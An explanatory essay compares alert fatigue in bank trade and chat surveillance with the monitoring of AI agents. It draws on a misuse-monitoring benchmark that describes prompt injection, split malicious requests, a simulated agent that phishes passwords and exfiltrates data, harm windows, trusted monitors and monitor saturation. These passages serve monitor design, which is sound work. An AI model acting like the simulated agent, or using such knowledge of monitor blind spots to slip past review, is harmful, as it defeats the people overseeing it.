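# What Financial Trade Surveillance Teaches About Alert Fatigue in Monitoring AI Agents

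## How banks watch traders and how AI developers watch agents

Trade surveillance scans a bank's orders and trades for signs of market abuse, and communications surveillance scans traders' emails and chat messages for the same signs. In both, software raises alerts for people to review, but it raises far more than they can read carefully. According to Informa Connect's *Market abuse and surveillance* (2019), seventeen banks surveyed by the accounting firm PwC generated over 40 million alerts in a year. Staff reviewed every one, but hardly any led to a report to a regulator.

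AI developers, including OpenAI, now have a similar problem. They let AI systems write code, send email and run commands with little supervision. Other software scans what those systems do, and people have to review what it flags. As at the banks, almost all the flagged activity is harmless. People who dismiss one false alarm after another tend to look less closely at the next or become reluctant to act on it, which is called alert fatigue.

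The following terms apply to both trade surveillance and agent monitoring. The monitor is the automated system that scores messages, trades or agent actions and flags some of them as alerts. Reviewers are the people who read alerts and decide whether to close or escalate them. A case is one or more alerts under investigation, and a report is a case that the firm sends to an authority.

### What the banks look for

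*Market abuse*, a guidance page from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), lists four civil offences: insider dealing, unlawful disclosure, market manipulation and attempted manipulation. Insider dealing means trading on price-moving information that the public does not have. Of the 3,806 suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) that the FCA received from firms in 2025, 3,124 concerned insider dealing and 679 concerned manipulation. A monitor can look for insider dealing by checking whether a client bought just before an announcement moved the price, but anybody who bought that week for ordinary reasons triggers the same rule.

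Spoofing is one of the more common forms of manipulation. The trader places an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can trade against it, often to give a false picture of supply or demand. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 explicitly banned spoofing on US derivatives markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2013) issued guidance on how it would interpret the ban. Traders cancel orders all day for legitimate reasons, so identifying spoofing depends on the trader's intent, which a computer cannot observe from the cancelled order. Industry groups complained that, without a test of manipulative intent, the new powers would catch many legitimate practices that look exactly like the banned ones. The CFTC declined to add such a test, though the intent to cancel remains part of the definition of spoofing.

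Collusion between traders at different banks may leave little trace in either bank's trading records, which is one reason for banks to read traders' messages too. In February 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) announced fines totalling £104.46 million for Citi, HSBC, Morgan Stanley and Royal Bank of Canada. Individual traders had shared sensitive pricing information about UK government bonds in one-to-one Bloomberg chatrooms between 2009 and 2013. Deutsche Bank, which had reported its own part in the chats, paid nothing. One Deutsche Bank trader had exchanged such information with two traders at Royal Bank of Canada, one at a time, on 41 dates over about three and a half years. Even this much collusion made up very little of what traders typed over that period.

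A monitor's alerts depend on the thresholds the bank chooses. The FCA's *Market Watch 69* (2022), a newsletter on its dealings with small and medium-sized firms, gives the example of price moves. A move that would be notable in a government bond may be routine in the shares of a small company. A firm that applies one threshold to both will either miss abuse in the bond or, if it sets the threshold low enough to catch that abuse, give its reviewers too many false alerts about the shares.

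### The legal duty to monitor and report

The law requires banks to monitor trading. In the UK, the duty comes from the Market Abuse Regulation, a 2014 EU law that the country kept, with amendments, after leaving the EU. Under *Article 16 Prevention and detection of market abuse*, anyone who professionally arranges or executes transactions must have effective systems to detect and report suspicious orders and trades. They must notify the FCA without delay if they reasonably suspect insider dealing or manipulation, attempted or completed. Exchanges and other trading venues have a similar duty, which also covers preventing abuse.

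*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (2016), which applies in the EU and, in an adapted form, in the UK, sets out the detailed requirements. Firms must monitor all orders and transactions, including orders that a trader later changes or cancels. They must have systems that produce alerts, and they must ensure "an appropriate level of human analysis". The regulation ties a firm's arrangements to the scale, size and nature of its business but leaves the headcount to the firm. The FCA Handbook's *Article 2 General requirements* repeats the monitoring duty for UK firms and names the FCA as the recipient of their STORs. The FCA's *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026) does not specify a headcount either. It calls for a "risk-based, proportionate framework".

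The EU regulation was written in the expectation that reviewers would dismiss most alerts. A recital (explanatory text before the binding articles) says firms should not report every order or trade that triggers an internal alert, because the law requires them to judge case by case whether the suspicion is reasonable. They must still keep a record of each analysis for five years, with their reasons for reporting or not reporting. Firms are also expected to use the suspicions they dropped to refine their systems and to spot repeated behaviour that looks innocent one trade at a time.

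FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, oversees American brokers. Its *3110. Supervision* requires a registered principal, a supervisor with the right licence, to review the firm's securities transactions, correspondence and internal messages. Firms must have a process for spotting trades that may involve insider trading or manipulation, and must promptly investigate any they find. The American rule explicitly covers messages, while the European duty applies to orders and transactions. FINRA's *Digital Communication* adds that a firm that lets staff use a messaging app for business must preserve the business messages and supervise how staff use the app.

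FINRA lets a firm use a risk-based system that directs detailed review to the areas with the greatest numbers and risks of violations, so a principal does not have to examine everything closely. But the rule includes a warning useful to anyone designing a review queue: "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." The firm must record the reviewer, the message, the date and what it did about any significant problem. FINRA can check that record fairly easily, but it is much harder to check whether the reviewer was paying attention.

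The reviewers usually work in compliance, a department separate from the trading desks. Some firms rely instead on the traders and salespeople in the front office, and the FCA sees obvious dangers in that. Staff whose pay depends on a client's business may not want to escalate the client's trades, and staff who know what triggers an escalation might tell the client. Other firms delegate the work to a team elsewhere in the group or to an outside company, which the law allows, but the delegating firm remains responsible. In a small number of cases, the FCA found UK compliance teams with almost no understanding of the surveillance their parent group ran for them. After the FCA asked about it, those teams looked into the surveillance and found that it did not work for the UK business.

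### What an agent's monitor reads

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an AI agent as essentially a language model run in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, which is a command for another program to do something such as search the web, run code or send an email. The tool's output is added to the conversation, and the loop repeats. The full record of one run, including its messages, tool calls and any recorded reasoning, is the agent's trajectory.

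Monitors differ in how much of that record they get (for example, the whole trajectory so far or only the latest action) and in how often they check it. In Pramod and colleagues' set-up, a language model gives each step it checks a suspicion score from 1 to 10, averaged over several attempts, and the system raises an alert as soon as the score reaches a chosen threshold. The harm may start with a user who splits a malicious job into innocent-looking pieces, or with an outsider who plants instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. Research on AI control focuses on a different possibility, that the agent itself is the source of the harm. Developers worried about this often use a trusted monitor, an AI monitor they judge unlikely to work against them, often because it is a weaker model than the agent it watches.

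Human review is needed because a suspicion score doesn't establish that an agent did anything wrong. Suppose an agent drafts an email asking a company's staff to confirm their passwords. The email could be part of a theft or the security team's annual drill, and the wording might be identical in both cases. A person who can look into who asked for it, and why, has a better chance of telling which it is. But a developer has a limited review budget, which is the amount of human review available in a period. Pramod and colleagues treat this budget as fixed and look for the monitor that catches the most harm within it.

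### Review afterwards and approval beforehand

Trade surveillance mostly examines trades after they have happened, with the aim of reporting and punishing misconduct and discouraging more of it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* allows a firm to report a trade much later if subsequent events make it look suspicious, as long as the firm can justify the delay.

Finance also requires prior approval for some messages that brokers send to customers. Under the rules described in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), a written message to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days is a retail communication, and with some exceptions a principal must approve it before anyone sends it. A message to 25 or fewer is correspondence, which the firm may review under its own procedures.

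In July 2026 FINRA proposed loosening this by letting firms decide according to risk which retail communications need approval in advance. For the rest, firms would rely on staff training, surveillance and follow-up. One reason is the speed and volume of messages that AI can generate. Comments on the proposal closed in September. FINRA would also do one of its own checks later. Firms currently file certain fund advertisements containing performance rankings with FINRA at least ten business days before using them, and would instead file them within ten business days afterwards. From 2023 to 2025 FINRA received 1,315 such filings and found 176 of them, about 13%, in breach of its standards. FINRA considers the extra risk from the change relatively small.

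That may well be right for advertisements, since a firm can withdraw a misleading one and correct it. Some agent actions are harder to undo. Pramod and colleagues point out that nobody can recall stolen data, and they describe a simulated run in which an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back and logs in with them. At message 68 it mails the stolen data to the attacker. An alert at message 71 would be accurate but too late to keep the data in. An alert at message 1, before anything has gone wrong, would only disrupt the agent's work.

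They define the harm window as the stretch from the first harmful commitment to the completion of the attacker's goal. In their test data, its median length is ten messages when a user has split up a malicious request and two when the instructions came from a planted text. A reviewer can't be expected to read and judge an alert in the time an agent takes to produce two messages, so unless the system holds the agent at that point, the attack will be complete before the reviewer can act.

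If the agent is held until a person reviews the alert, every false alert stops work that was fine, and the reviewer knows that someone is waiting. A developer can also let the monitor block the action automatically and have a person review the block later, which protects the data but leaves innocent users stuck in the meantime. For reversible actions, reviewing the action afterwards is probably good enough, and it is much closer to what banks do.

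### Counting the errors

People easily misread percentages when they argue about monitors, so here is an invented example. A monitor scores 1,000 items, which could be trades, messages or trajectories, and 10 of them are truly bad.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly bad | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 72 | 918 | 990 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all monitored items that are truly bad, here 1%. The monitor flags 8 of the 10 bad items, so its *catch rate*, which AI papers usually call recall, is 80%. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 72 out of 990, or about 7%. Reviewers see only the 80 alerts, of which 8 are bad. The *precision*, or share of alerts that are truly bad, is therefore 10%, and the *false-alert share*, or share of alerts that turn out harmless, is 90%.

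Reviewers also have a catch rate. If the monitor flags 8 of 10 bad items, and reviewers recognise 6 of those 8 and close the other two, the reviewers' catch rate is 75% and the combined catch rate is 60%.

The same monitor has a false-positive rate of 7% and a false-alert share of 90%, and people in the surveillance industry usually mean the second number when they say "false positive rate". PwC's article for Informa Connect reports a "false positive population of 99.99%". That figure is a share of alerts, and a rough one, because it counts every alert that did not end in a STOR as false. An AI researcher who took it for a false-positive rate would conclude that the banks' systems flag almost every harmless message and trade.

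Pramod and colleagues use the term in the strict sense, and measure how much harm a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless trajectories. They avoid scores that shift with the base rate, because misuse is much more common in a benchmark built to study it than in real use. For the same reason, a monitor's precision on a test set full of attacks is a poor guide to how many of the alerts its reviewers see in ordinary use will be real.

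Suppose the reviewers in the example have time to read only 40 items properly. The developer could raise the threshold until only 40 alerts remain, but would probably lose some of the 8 bad items along with the harmless ones. It could hire more reviewers. Or it could let the same people skim all 80, in which case the monitor's catch rate would stay at 80% but the reviewers' would fall by an amount nobody has measured. Banks have had to decide for years, at far larger volumes, how many alerts a monitor should raise and how many people should read them, and AI developers now face the same choice.

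## From a flagged message to a report, and how few alerts get there

Suppose a trader at a bank sends a client the message "keep this between us", followed by a second message, "but I'd get some before Thursday". On Thursday a listed company announces a merger and its shares jump. The trader may have passed on inside information, or the two may have been talking about concert tickets. At a large bank, the exchange could go through a monitor, a first-level reviewer, a specialist investigator and the compliance department before anyone reported it to the regulator, and most alerts never get that far.

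### What the monitor flags

Chat software logs a new message each time somebody presses enter, so the trader's remark reaches the monitor as two messages. This partly explains why firms have so many messages to scan. A-Team Insight's *AI and the Operational Reality of e-Comms Surveillance* uses interviews with compliance and technology executives at 16 financial firms, conducted for a 2026 study that the compliance software company Saifr commissioned. The largest institutions reported scanning 10 to 20 million messages a day.

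Many monitors still rely on lexicons, which are lists of words and phrases that trigger an alert. "Keep this between us" is an obvious entry, but "I'd get some before Thursday" is too ordinary to include. If a remark contained both, the lexicon would flag the request for secrecy and miss the advice to buy, which matters more. It would also flag a harmless message about a colleague's surprise party. Saifr's *Top 3 Challenges Driving AI Adoption in Electronic Communications Surveillance* gives a similar example, a chat about baseball that mentions "stealing bases". In 1LoD's *The 2026 Surveillance Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2026), which covers surveillance heads at financial institutions, more than half of firms used over 1,000 lexicons, though 37% used fewer than 250.

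A language model can read the two messages together, along with any earlier ones. Some banks keep the lexicon and have a language model filter its alerts. That would remove the alert about the surprise party, but it can't recover a message that the lexicon never flagged. The alternative is to have the model look for risky conversations from the start. A vendor quoted by A-Team Insight considers filtering far less effective than this, though vendors have a commercial interest in what banks buy. Only 8% of the firms in 1LoD's survey had AI fully embedded in their communications surveillance. One surveillance head thought that people weren't yet comfortable with either lexicons or the newer models, and were probably using "a bit of both".

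Language causes trouble too. One bank told 1LoD that its first attempt at monitoring Hindi failed on messages staff typed on English keyboards. If the trader and the client had chatted that way, the monitor might not have raised an alert.

One large global bank in the A-Team study scanned about 5.5 million messages a day and raised alerts on 0.1% of them. Saifr puts the number of alerts at 7,000. Nobody reviews the other 5.49 million messages unless the bank samples them, so the monitor removes far more messages than any other stage.

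PwC's 2019 survey found that staff reviewed every alert. By 2026, according to 1LoD, some banks were using automated tools to sort communications alerts before staff saw them. Banks also seemed to rely heavily on filters or sampling to keep the number of alerts manageable, so the trader's message could raise an alert that no person opens.

### The first person to read it

If anyone opens the alert, it will usually be a first-level reviewer, who weeds out alerts with a harmless explanation. For the trader's message, the reviewer reads the conversation around it. If the earlier messages are about a concert, the reviewer closes the alert and records why, but if they are about a company's shares, the reviewer escalates it. The decision is harder when neither person says what "some" refers to, perhaps because they had already discussed it by phone.

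Banks treat first-level review of messages as high-volume work and send much of it to cheaper locations. About a third of communications surveillance staff work in offshore centres, according to 1LoD, while 58% of trade surveillance staff work in financial centres such as London, New York or Hong Kong. PwC's *Protecting against market abuse and conduct risk* describes how false alerts from lexicons force banks to enlarge their review teams, which raises doubts about whether the reviewers have the skills and experience to find the subtler cases of abuse.

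First-level reviewers may not see the trades either. At 48% of the firms in 1LoD's survey, none of the surveillance controls were linked to one another, and no firm had a working system that combined trades and messages before raising an alert. A reviewer who knew the client had bought 50,000 shares on Wednesday would read the chat very differently.

Vendors now offer to replace first-level reviewers with AI agents, and some banks, mostly mid-sized ones, are accepting. Others reject outside triage of any kind. The head of trade surveillance at a large US investment bank told 1LoD that the bank would "absolutely never do that", because it would lose control of a core process.

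### Investigation and escalation

Second-level investigators are specialists who bring in evidence from outside the chat. With a possible insider trade, the analyst has to find out why the price moved. Capco's *Surveillance Newsletter* (2026), from a consultancy that develops AI tools for this work, compares two trades that look alike. In one, the share price rose with the whole market, which usually explains the profit. In the other, it jumped on an unexpected merger, and anyone who knew about the merger in advance had a strong reason to buy. Capco says the initial review of an insider-trading alert takes 10 to 30 minutes, depending on how complicated the case and the news are.

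Suspected manipulation can take longer to review. Investigators may have to reconstruct the order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell at each moment, and then compare the trader's behaviour across several trading venues.

In the trader's case, an investigator would want to know whether the client bought shares in the merging company before Thursday, whether the client often traded that stock, and how the trader could have known about the merger. If the client bought nothing, or bought the same stock every week, the investigator would probably close the case. If the client made a large purchase on Wednesday and had never traded the stock before, the investigator would keep the case open. That purchase may well have triggered an alert in the bank's trade surveillance too, and the bank would then have at least two alerts for the same case.

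The case then goes to compliance, which decides whether to report it. Banks have reason to keep this decision away from the trading business. Some participants in 1LoD's survey recalled investigations in which the business resisted sharing information or tried to shape the inquiry. At 78% of firms, the head of market abuse surveillance reports to the head of compliance.

A reasonable suspicion is enough for a STOR. Compliance doesn't have to establish that the client had inside information, and the bank may file before it has finished investigating. According to A-Team Insight's *ACA Insights from FCA 2024 STORS Report (Insider Dealing Dominates)*, the compliance firm ACA finds that many firms now file earlier because of time pressure and gaps in their data.

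### What happens to the report

For the FCA, a STOR is rather like an alert. The FCA's *Information on number suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) received by UKFIU* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, describes a triage much like the banks'. FCA staff assess every STOR, aiming to do so within 30 days, and typically either close it or open a preliminary review to gather more information. They may also pass it to a regulator abroad. In 2024 the whole process, including any preliminary review, took 80 days on average. On 30 September 2025 the FCA had 71 preliminary reviews open.

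The FCA opens formal investigations on only a "tiny fraction" of the reports it receives, according to Tom Bushnell, a partner at the law firm Hickman & Rose (*Tom Bushnell helps explain 21% drop in insider dealing STORs*, 2026).

The number of reports has fallen substantially since 2018. The FCA received 5,926 STORs in 2018 and 5,455 in 2019, according to MoneyAge's *FCA records fewer suspicious reports during 2019*. A-Team Insight reports totals of 4,375 for 2023 and 4,528 for 2024, and in 2025 the FCA received 3,806. Reports of insider dealing accounted for all of the 2025 drop, while reports of manipulation rose from 581 to 679. Firms also sent the FCA 302 market observations in 2025, as Financial Institutions News (2026) reports. Firms use these to report activity that doesn't suit a STOR, and nearly 200 of them concerned manipulation.

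It isn't clear why the total has fallen. When the numbers dipped in 2019, the FCA mentioned that some firms had taken more robust steps against financial crime. Bushnell thinks recent enforcement is probably one of many factors behind the 2025 drop. Fewer reports could mean that there is less abuse or that firms are finding less of it.

### The published figures

Two more surveys deal with trade surveillance. Lambert (2023), *Trade Surveillance Teams Under the Pump as Volumes and Volatility Grow*, reported on one by the research firm Acuiti. Lambert (2025), *Survey Sees Compliance "Alert Fatigue"*, covered another by Datos Insights and Eventus, which sells surveillance software.

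| Survey | Who answered | Who paid or sponsored | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2019, in Informa Connect | 17 banks | PwC's own survey | One STOR per 12,000 alerts in Europe, the Middle East and Africa |
| Acuiti, 2023, in Lambert | 64 firms | Eventus | Almost 90% said fewer than one alert in ten needed intervention or reporting |
| Eventus and Datos, 2025, in Lambert | 20 banks and broker-dealers | Eventus was co-author | 70% had "false positive rates" above 25% |
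| A-Team, 2026, in A-Team Insight | 16 firms | Saifr | False-alert shares above 90%, and as high as 99% |
| 1LoD, 2026 | Heads of surveillance | Software companies, including MCO and Global Relay | One bank's estimate of 650,000 communications alerts a year, and a tenth as many trade alerts |

Only PwC's ratio directly compares alerts with STORs. The 17 banks raised 11 million alerts a year in the region. At one STOR per 12,000 alerts, that is roughly 900 STORs a year, or about one per bank per week. The ratio is seven years old, and a newer comparable one is hard to find.

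Several of the sponsors sell software meant to cut false alerts, so they benefit when the problem looks bad. *Surveillance at a crossroads* (Clarke, 2026), for example, summarises the 1LoD survey on Global Relay's website and ends by recommending Global Relay's platform. But the people who run surveillance, who have no such product to sell, make the same complaint. In 1LoD's survey, 52% called the number of false alerts a high challenge and another 41% a medium one. A global head of trade surveillance said the industry was still trying to get from 99% false alerts to 95%, and questioned whether even that was worth much.

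### Under four minutes an alert

The 650,000 communications alerts a year in 1LoD's estimate come to 2,600 a day, assuming 250 working days. In the same survey, 80% of firms had the equivalent of 20 or fewer full-time staff reviewing such alerts each day. Each person on a team of 20 would have to review 130 alerts a day. In an eight-hour day with no breaks or meetings, that leaves just under four minutes per alert.

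This calculation combines one bank's alert volume with staffing figures from a survey of many firms, so it illustrates the load rather than describing an actual bank. A bank with that many alerts may well have a bigger team. Of the firms surveyed, 15% had 21 to 50 people reviewing communications alerts, 5% had 51 to 100, and none had more. With 100 reviewers, each alert would get about 18 minutes. If automated triage closed half the alerts first, the team of 20 would have over seven minutes for each of the rest. But some banks have even more alerts. The bank in the A-Team study with 7,000 a day would need about 54 reviewers to keep the load at 130 each.

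A chat reviewer who spends four minutes on an alert can easily recognise a conversation about concert tickets, but Capco gives 10 minutes as the minimum for a first look at an insider-trading alert. In four minutes, the reviewer can pass a suspicious message to a specialist but can't do much to check it. Reviewers and managers in the A-Team Insight study said they spent 40% to 60% of their time on false alerts. Since well over 90% of alerts were false, they presumably closed most of those quickly and spent much longer on the few alerts that looked real.

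Trade surveillance has more reviewers and fewer alerts than the surveillance of emails and chats. The bank in 1LoD's estimate would have about 65,000 trade alerts a year, or 260 a day. If it had 20 reviewers, each would get 13 a day and could spend about 37 minutes per alert. Many firms have more than 20 reviewers, and 11% have over 100. 1LoD concludes that banks still see trade surveillance as their main way to detect market abuse, and notes that a trade alert can take much longer to investigate than a suspicious email or chat.

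Even that comfortable figure depends on which estimate of alert volume one uses. According to Capco, large institutions can have more than a million trade alerts a year, about 15 times as many as the bank in 1LoD's estimate. Reviewing a million alerts would take more than 80 full-time reviewers at ten minutes per alert, or 250 at half an hour. Capco's review times apply only to insider-trading alerts, so the real requirement could be quite different, but two large banks can clearly face very different amounts of work.

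### Why the ratios don't line up

PwC's figure of one in 12,000 is compatible with Acuiti's figure of fewer than one in ten, so the two are not evidence that surveillance improved a thousandfold in four years. Acuiti also asked about a much looser standard, counting any alert that needed "some level of intervention or reporting", which might include a case that the firm looked into and then dropped.

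PwC's ratio also compares alerts with reports, but one report can rest on many alerts. The trader's chat and the client's purchases might together have raised ten. If that were typical, one alert in 1,200 would have contributed to a STOR. Grouping alerts into cases makes the ratio less extreme, but most alerts would be useful by this measure only if each report rested on more than 6,000 of them.

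Some alerts are useful without leading to a STOR. In 1LoD's survey, 89% of firms used their communications surveillance to look for signs of bad workplace culture as well as market abuse. If a reviewer finds a trader bullying a junior colleague, that is real misconduct, but the bank wouldn't report it as a suspicious transaction. A bank that counts every alert without a STOR as false would therefore count this alert as false.

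PwC also excluded STORs that began with the front office, for instance when a salesperson noticed something odd about a client's order. That makes sense for judging the monitor, which had nothing to do with those reports, but it means the ratio can't be checked by dividing a bank's alerts by all the STORs it filed. Dividing the industry's alerts by the FCA's annual total doesn't work either, because that total includes reports from trading venues and leaves out those that banks send to regulators elsewhere.

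The Eventus and Datos figure is the strangest. If 70% of firms had false positive rates above 25%, then the other 30%, or six of the 20, had rates of 25% or less. If this rate means the share of alerts that were false, at least three-quarters of those six firms' alerts were real, whereas the firms in A-Team's interviews put the share of real alerts at under a tenth. Lambert doesn't define "false", but the six firms seem more likely to be using the word in a narrower sense than to have extraordinarily good monitors. They might, for example, apply it to an alert that fired because of faulty data, but not to one that correctly picked out an unusual trade with an innocent explanation.

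None of the surveys measures a monitor's precision, the share of its alerts that concern real abuse. The FCA describes STORs as reports of "suspicions of potential market abuse", and some will concern honest trades. Counting those as successes makes the monitor look better than it is. Reviewers will also have closed some alerts about real abuse, and counting those as false alarms makes it look worse. For example, a reviewer might decide after three minutes that a trader was talking about concert tickets when the trader was talking about a merger.

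## Why most alerts are false, and how far a better monitor helps

Most surveillance alerts are false mainly because misconduct is rare. Bad monitors, such as a lexicon that flags every request for secrecy, make the problem worse. But even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alerts when nearly everything it scores is harmless.

### How rarity swamps accuracy

Suppose a monitor scores a million messages, of which 100 (one in 10,000) are bad. It catches 90% of the bad messages and flags only 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones. Reviewers then receive 90 real alerts and 9,999 false ones, so 99.1% of the 10,089 alerts are false.

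Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the precision of any monitor. A developer can test how often the monitor flags a bad message, but a reviewer wants to know how often a flagged message is bad. The rule converts one into the other:

precision = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The top of the fraction is the share of all scored items that are real alerts, and the bottom is the share that are alerts of any kind. By the same rule, the ratio of real to false alerts equals the ratio of bad to harmless items multiplied by the catch rate over the false-positive rate. In the example, the monitor is 90 times as likely to flag a bad message as a harmless one. But harmless messages are 9,999 times as common, so there are about 111 false alerts for every real one.

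Raising the catch rate does little about this, because it can't go above 100%. Even if a monitor caught all 100 bad messages, 99.0% of its alerts would still be false. Lowering the false-positive rate helps far more, as these figures show for the same million messages with the catch rate held at 90%.

| False-positive rate | Real alerts | False alerts | False-alert share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 99% |
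| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 92% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 10% |

Some banks' monitors are already quite selective by this measure. The bank in the A-Team study that scanned 5.5 million messages a day raised alerts on 0.1% of them, so it flagged at most about one harmless message in 1,000. If 99% of its alerts were false, about 55 a day were correct. A manager who saw only the 99% figure might well conclude that the monitor was useless.

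*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a positive test. The paper's example is a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

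Axelsson then imagined a small computer network with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two attempted break-ins a day, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. Even if the software caught every break-in, it would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson doubted that existing systems could reach the lower rate while still catching most intrusions. The number of break-ins was a guess, since real figures were hard to find, but the conclusion holds for any rare event. Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in break-ins. The same could happen with AI agents if the total number of runs grows faster than the number of harmful ones.

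Developers also have to decide whether to count actions or whole runs. Suppose a monitor flags one harmless action in 1,000, and an agent takes 50 actions in a run. If the monitor's mistakes are independent, it will flag about 5% of harmless runs. One developer could therefore report a false-positive rate of 0.1% for this monitor, and another could report 5%. A base rate for actions can't be used with a false-positive rate for runs.

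### From 99% false to 95%

If the catch rate stays the same, cutting the false-alert share from 99% to 95% removes 80% of a bank's alerts without losing any real ones. Reviewers would read 20 alerts for every real one instead of 100. A team of 20 that now receives 650,000 alerts a year would have about 18 minutes for each, up from just under four. Even going from 99% to 98% would halve the number of alerts, whereas going from 50% to 49% would hardly change it.

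The global head of trade surveillance in 1LoD's survey nevertheless doubted that getting to 95% was worth much. 1LoD doesn't give the reasons. The doubt is hard to defend on workload alone, but the bank might lose some real alerts. 1LoD reports that banks filter message alerts aggressively because they consider those alerts less valuable. Banks worry more about missing something in trade surveillance, so they still employ large teams there, and some are opening more offshore centres.

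In an invented example, a monitor raises 1,000 alerts, ten of them real. After tuning, it raises 180, nine of them real, so it misses one real case it used to flag, and the false-alert share falls from 99% to 95%. The bank has 820 fewer alerts to review, which saves about 137 hours at ten minutes each. If hurried reviewers used to recognise six of the ten real alerts, and with more time they recognise eight of the nine, the bank catches more misconduct than before. If they already recognised nine of the ten, tuning can't increase the number they catch, though it still saves the hours. The head of surveillance may therefore be right about one bank and wrong about another, depending on what share of real alerts the reviewers recognise.

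A better monitor can also create more work. One respondent to 1LoD's survey warned that better technology can produce "higher detection volumes" that need careful planning. A new monitor that recognises kinds of misconduct the old one missed has a higher catch rate, but it also gives reviewers more to read unless its false-positive rate falls.

Banks have been spending more on AI, apparently without much reduction in false alerts. *Banks boost AI surveillance but operational gaps stay* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that more than 90% of institutions still work in "alert-heavy environments" and that the false-alert problem has not meaningfully improved since 2024. The figures come from 1LoD research that Shield, a surveillance vendor, commissioned. They match those in 1LoD's benchmarking survey, so they probably aren't separate evidence. The survey also asked firms how serious a challenge false alerts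 were, which doesn't measure how many they had. 1LoD attributes the lack of progress on messages to banks' expanded monitoring, which it says has offset improvements in vendors' tools. The share of firms monitoring more than 30 communication channels rose from 14% to 22% in two years.

### One firm's 98% cut

One firm in the A-Team study did far better, cutting its alerts from about 900,000 to 16,000 by tuning a large language model, according to A-Team Insight. With that 98% cut, a team that once had four minutes per alert would have more than three hours. The published account doesn't give the period these alerts cover or, more importantly, how many real alerts the firm lost.

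Suppose 99% of the original 900,000 alerts were false, the highest share that firms in the study mentioned. The firm would have started with 9,000 real alerts. If all of them are among the remaining 16,000, more than half of the alerts reviewers now read are real. But if 95% were false, the firm started with 45,000 real alerts, and the cut must have removed at least 29,000 of them. The cut could have kept every real alert only if more than about 98.2% of the original alerts were false.

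Saifr's *Electronic Communications Monitoring*, the sponsor's page about the same study, describes the cut slightly differently, as one in "white-noise alerts". If all 900,000 were noise, the firm lost nothing by removing them, but someone would have had to establish that they were noise. Reviewers' decisions to close the alerts after reading them would be some evidence, though reviewers make mistakes. The firm would have no evidence if it had simply accepted the language model's classification.

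A firm could also get from 900,000 alerts to 16,000 by deleting them at random. This would reduce its reviewers' workload just as much, but it would keep fewer than 2% of the real alerts. The language model may have done far better than that. If most of the 900,000 came from one badly chosen phrase in a lexicon, the model could quite plausibly have cut 98% of the alerts and lost almost no real ones. The firm could check by running the tuned model on old alerts that investigators had found to be serious, and by having people read a sample of the alerts it now drops.

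### AI as the first reviewer

Some banks are going further and letting AI close alerts that a first-level reviewer would otherwise read. Shield launched one such product in June (Tarre, 2026, *Shield adds AI agents to AmplifAI compliance suite*). Its Alert Closure Agent reads a flagged message and judges whether the alert reflects a real compliance problem. 1LoD describes other agents that collect information from several databases, put an alert in context, draft an explanation of what happened and run a first check on the analysis.

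It isn't clear how many banks rely on such agents. 1LoD's figures cover AI in surveillance generally, including the monitors themselves. For written communications, 70% of firms were testing or deploying AI and 8% had fully embedded it, compared with 9% for voice calls and none for trades. Only 7% of firms had a generative AI assistant for their analysts, though another 78% wanted one. The head of surveillance at a European bank said the bank had several AI projects running but "very few that you would call truly operational".

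One obstacle is validation, which means showing that a model works well enough to rely on. Model-risk teams at large banks validate models for everything from pricing to credit, and they now examine surveillance models too. When 1LoD asked firms to pick up to three main difficulties in managing model risk, 37% chose validating complex language models. Traditional rules are easier to test. The team runs a rule on last year's trades, sees which ones it flags, moves the threshold and runs it again. A given rule always produces the same alerts from the same trades, and anyone can see which condition triggered each one. A language model may give a different answer when run again on the same trades, and its stated reason may not be what produced the answer.

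Banks also have very few real cases to test with. Shield cites industry data showing that the average institution gets about a million first-level alerts a year, and that fewer than 0.02% of them, or fewer than 200, go beyond the first review. A program that closed every alert without reading it would agree with the human reviewers more than 99.98% of the time, so a vendor's claim of 99% agreement would not show that its product can identify the alerts that need further review.

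The bank has to test the agent on the rare alerts that mattered. Even if the agent misses none of *n* such cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by *n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The banks in PwC's 2019 survey averaged roughly one STOR a week from their monitors' alerts. An agent that correctly escalated a full year of those cases could still be missing about 6% of reportable cases. The test would also include only cases that people had recognised, so it wouldn't show how the agent handles the ones people miss.

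1LoD objects to some of this caution, asking why people should oversee an AI tool that analyses far more data than they can, when this just moves the bottleneck to the next step. The objection is reasonable if people must recheck every alert the agent closes. But a bank that checks none of them can't know the agent's catch rate. It would be in the same position as the firm with 16,000 alerts, except that its AI would be closing alerts instead of preventing them.

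### When harmless runs get the top score

AI developers whose monitor raises too many alerts can normally raise the threshold and accept a lower catch rate. This doesn't work for some monitors, because they give too many harmless runs the top score. Suppose a monitor scores 100 harmless runs from 1 to 10 and gives 63 of them a 10. Even with the threshold at 10, it flags 63% of harmless runs, and with any higher threshold it would flag nothing. Unless a monitor stops flagging runs altogether, its false-positive rate can't go below the share of harmless runs that get the top score. Pramod and colleagues call this minimum the saturation floor.

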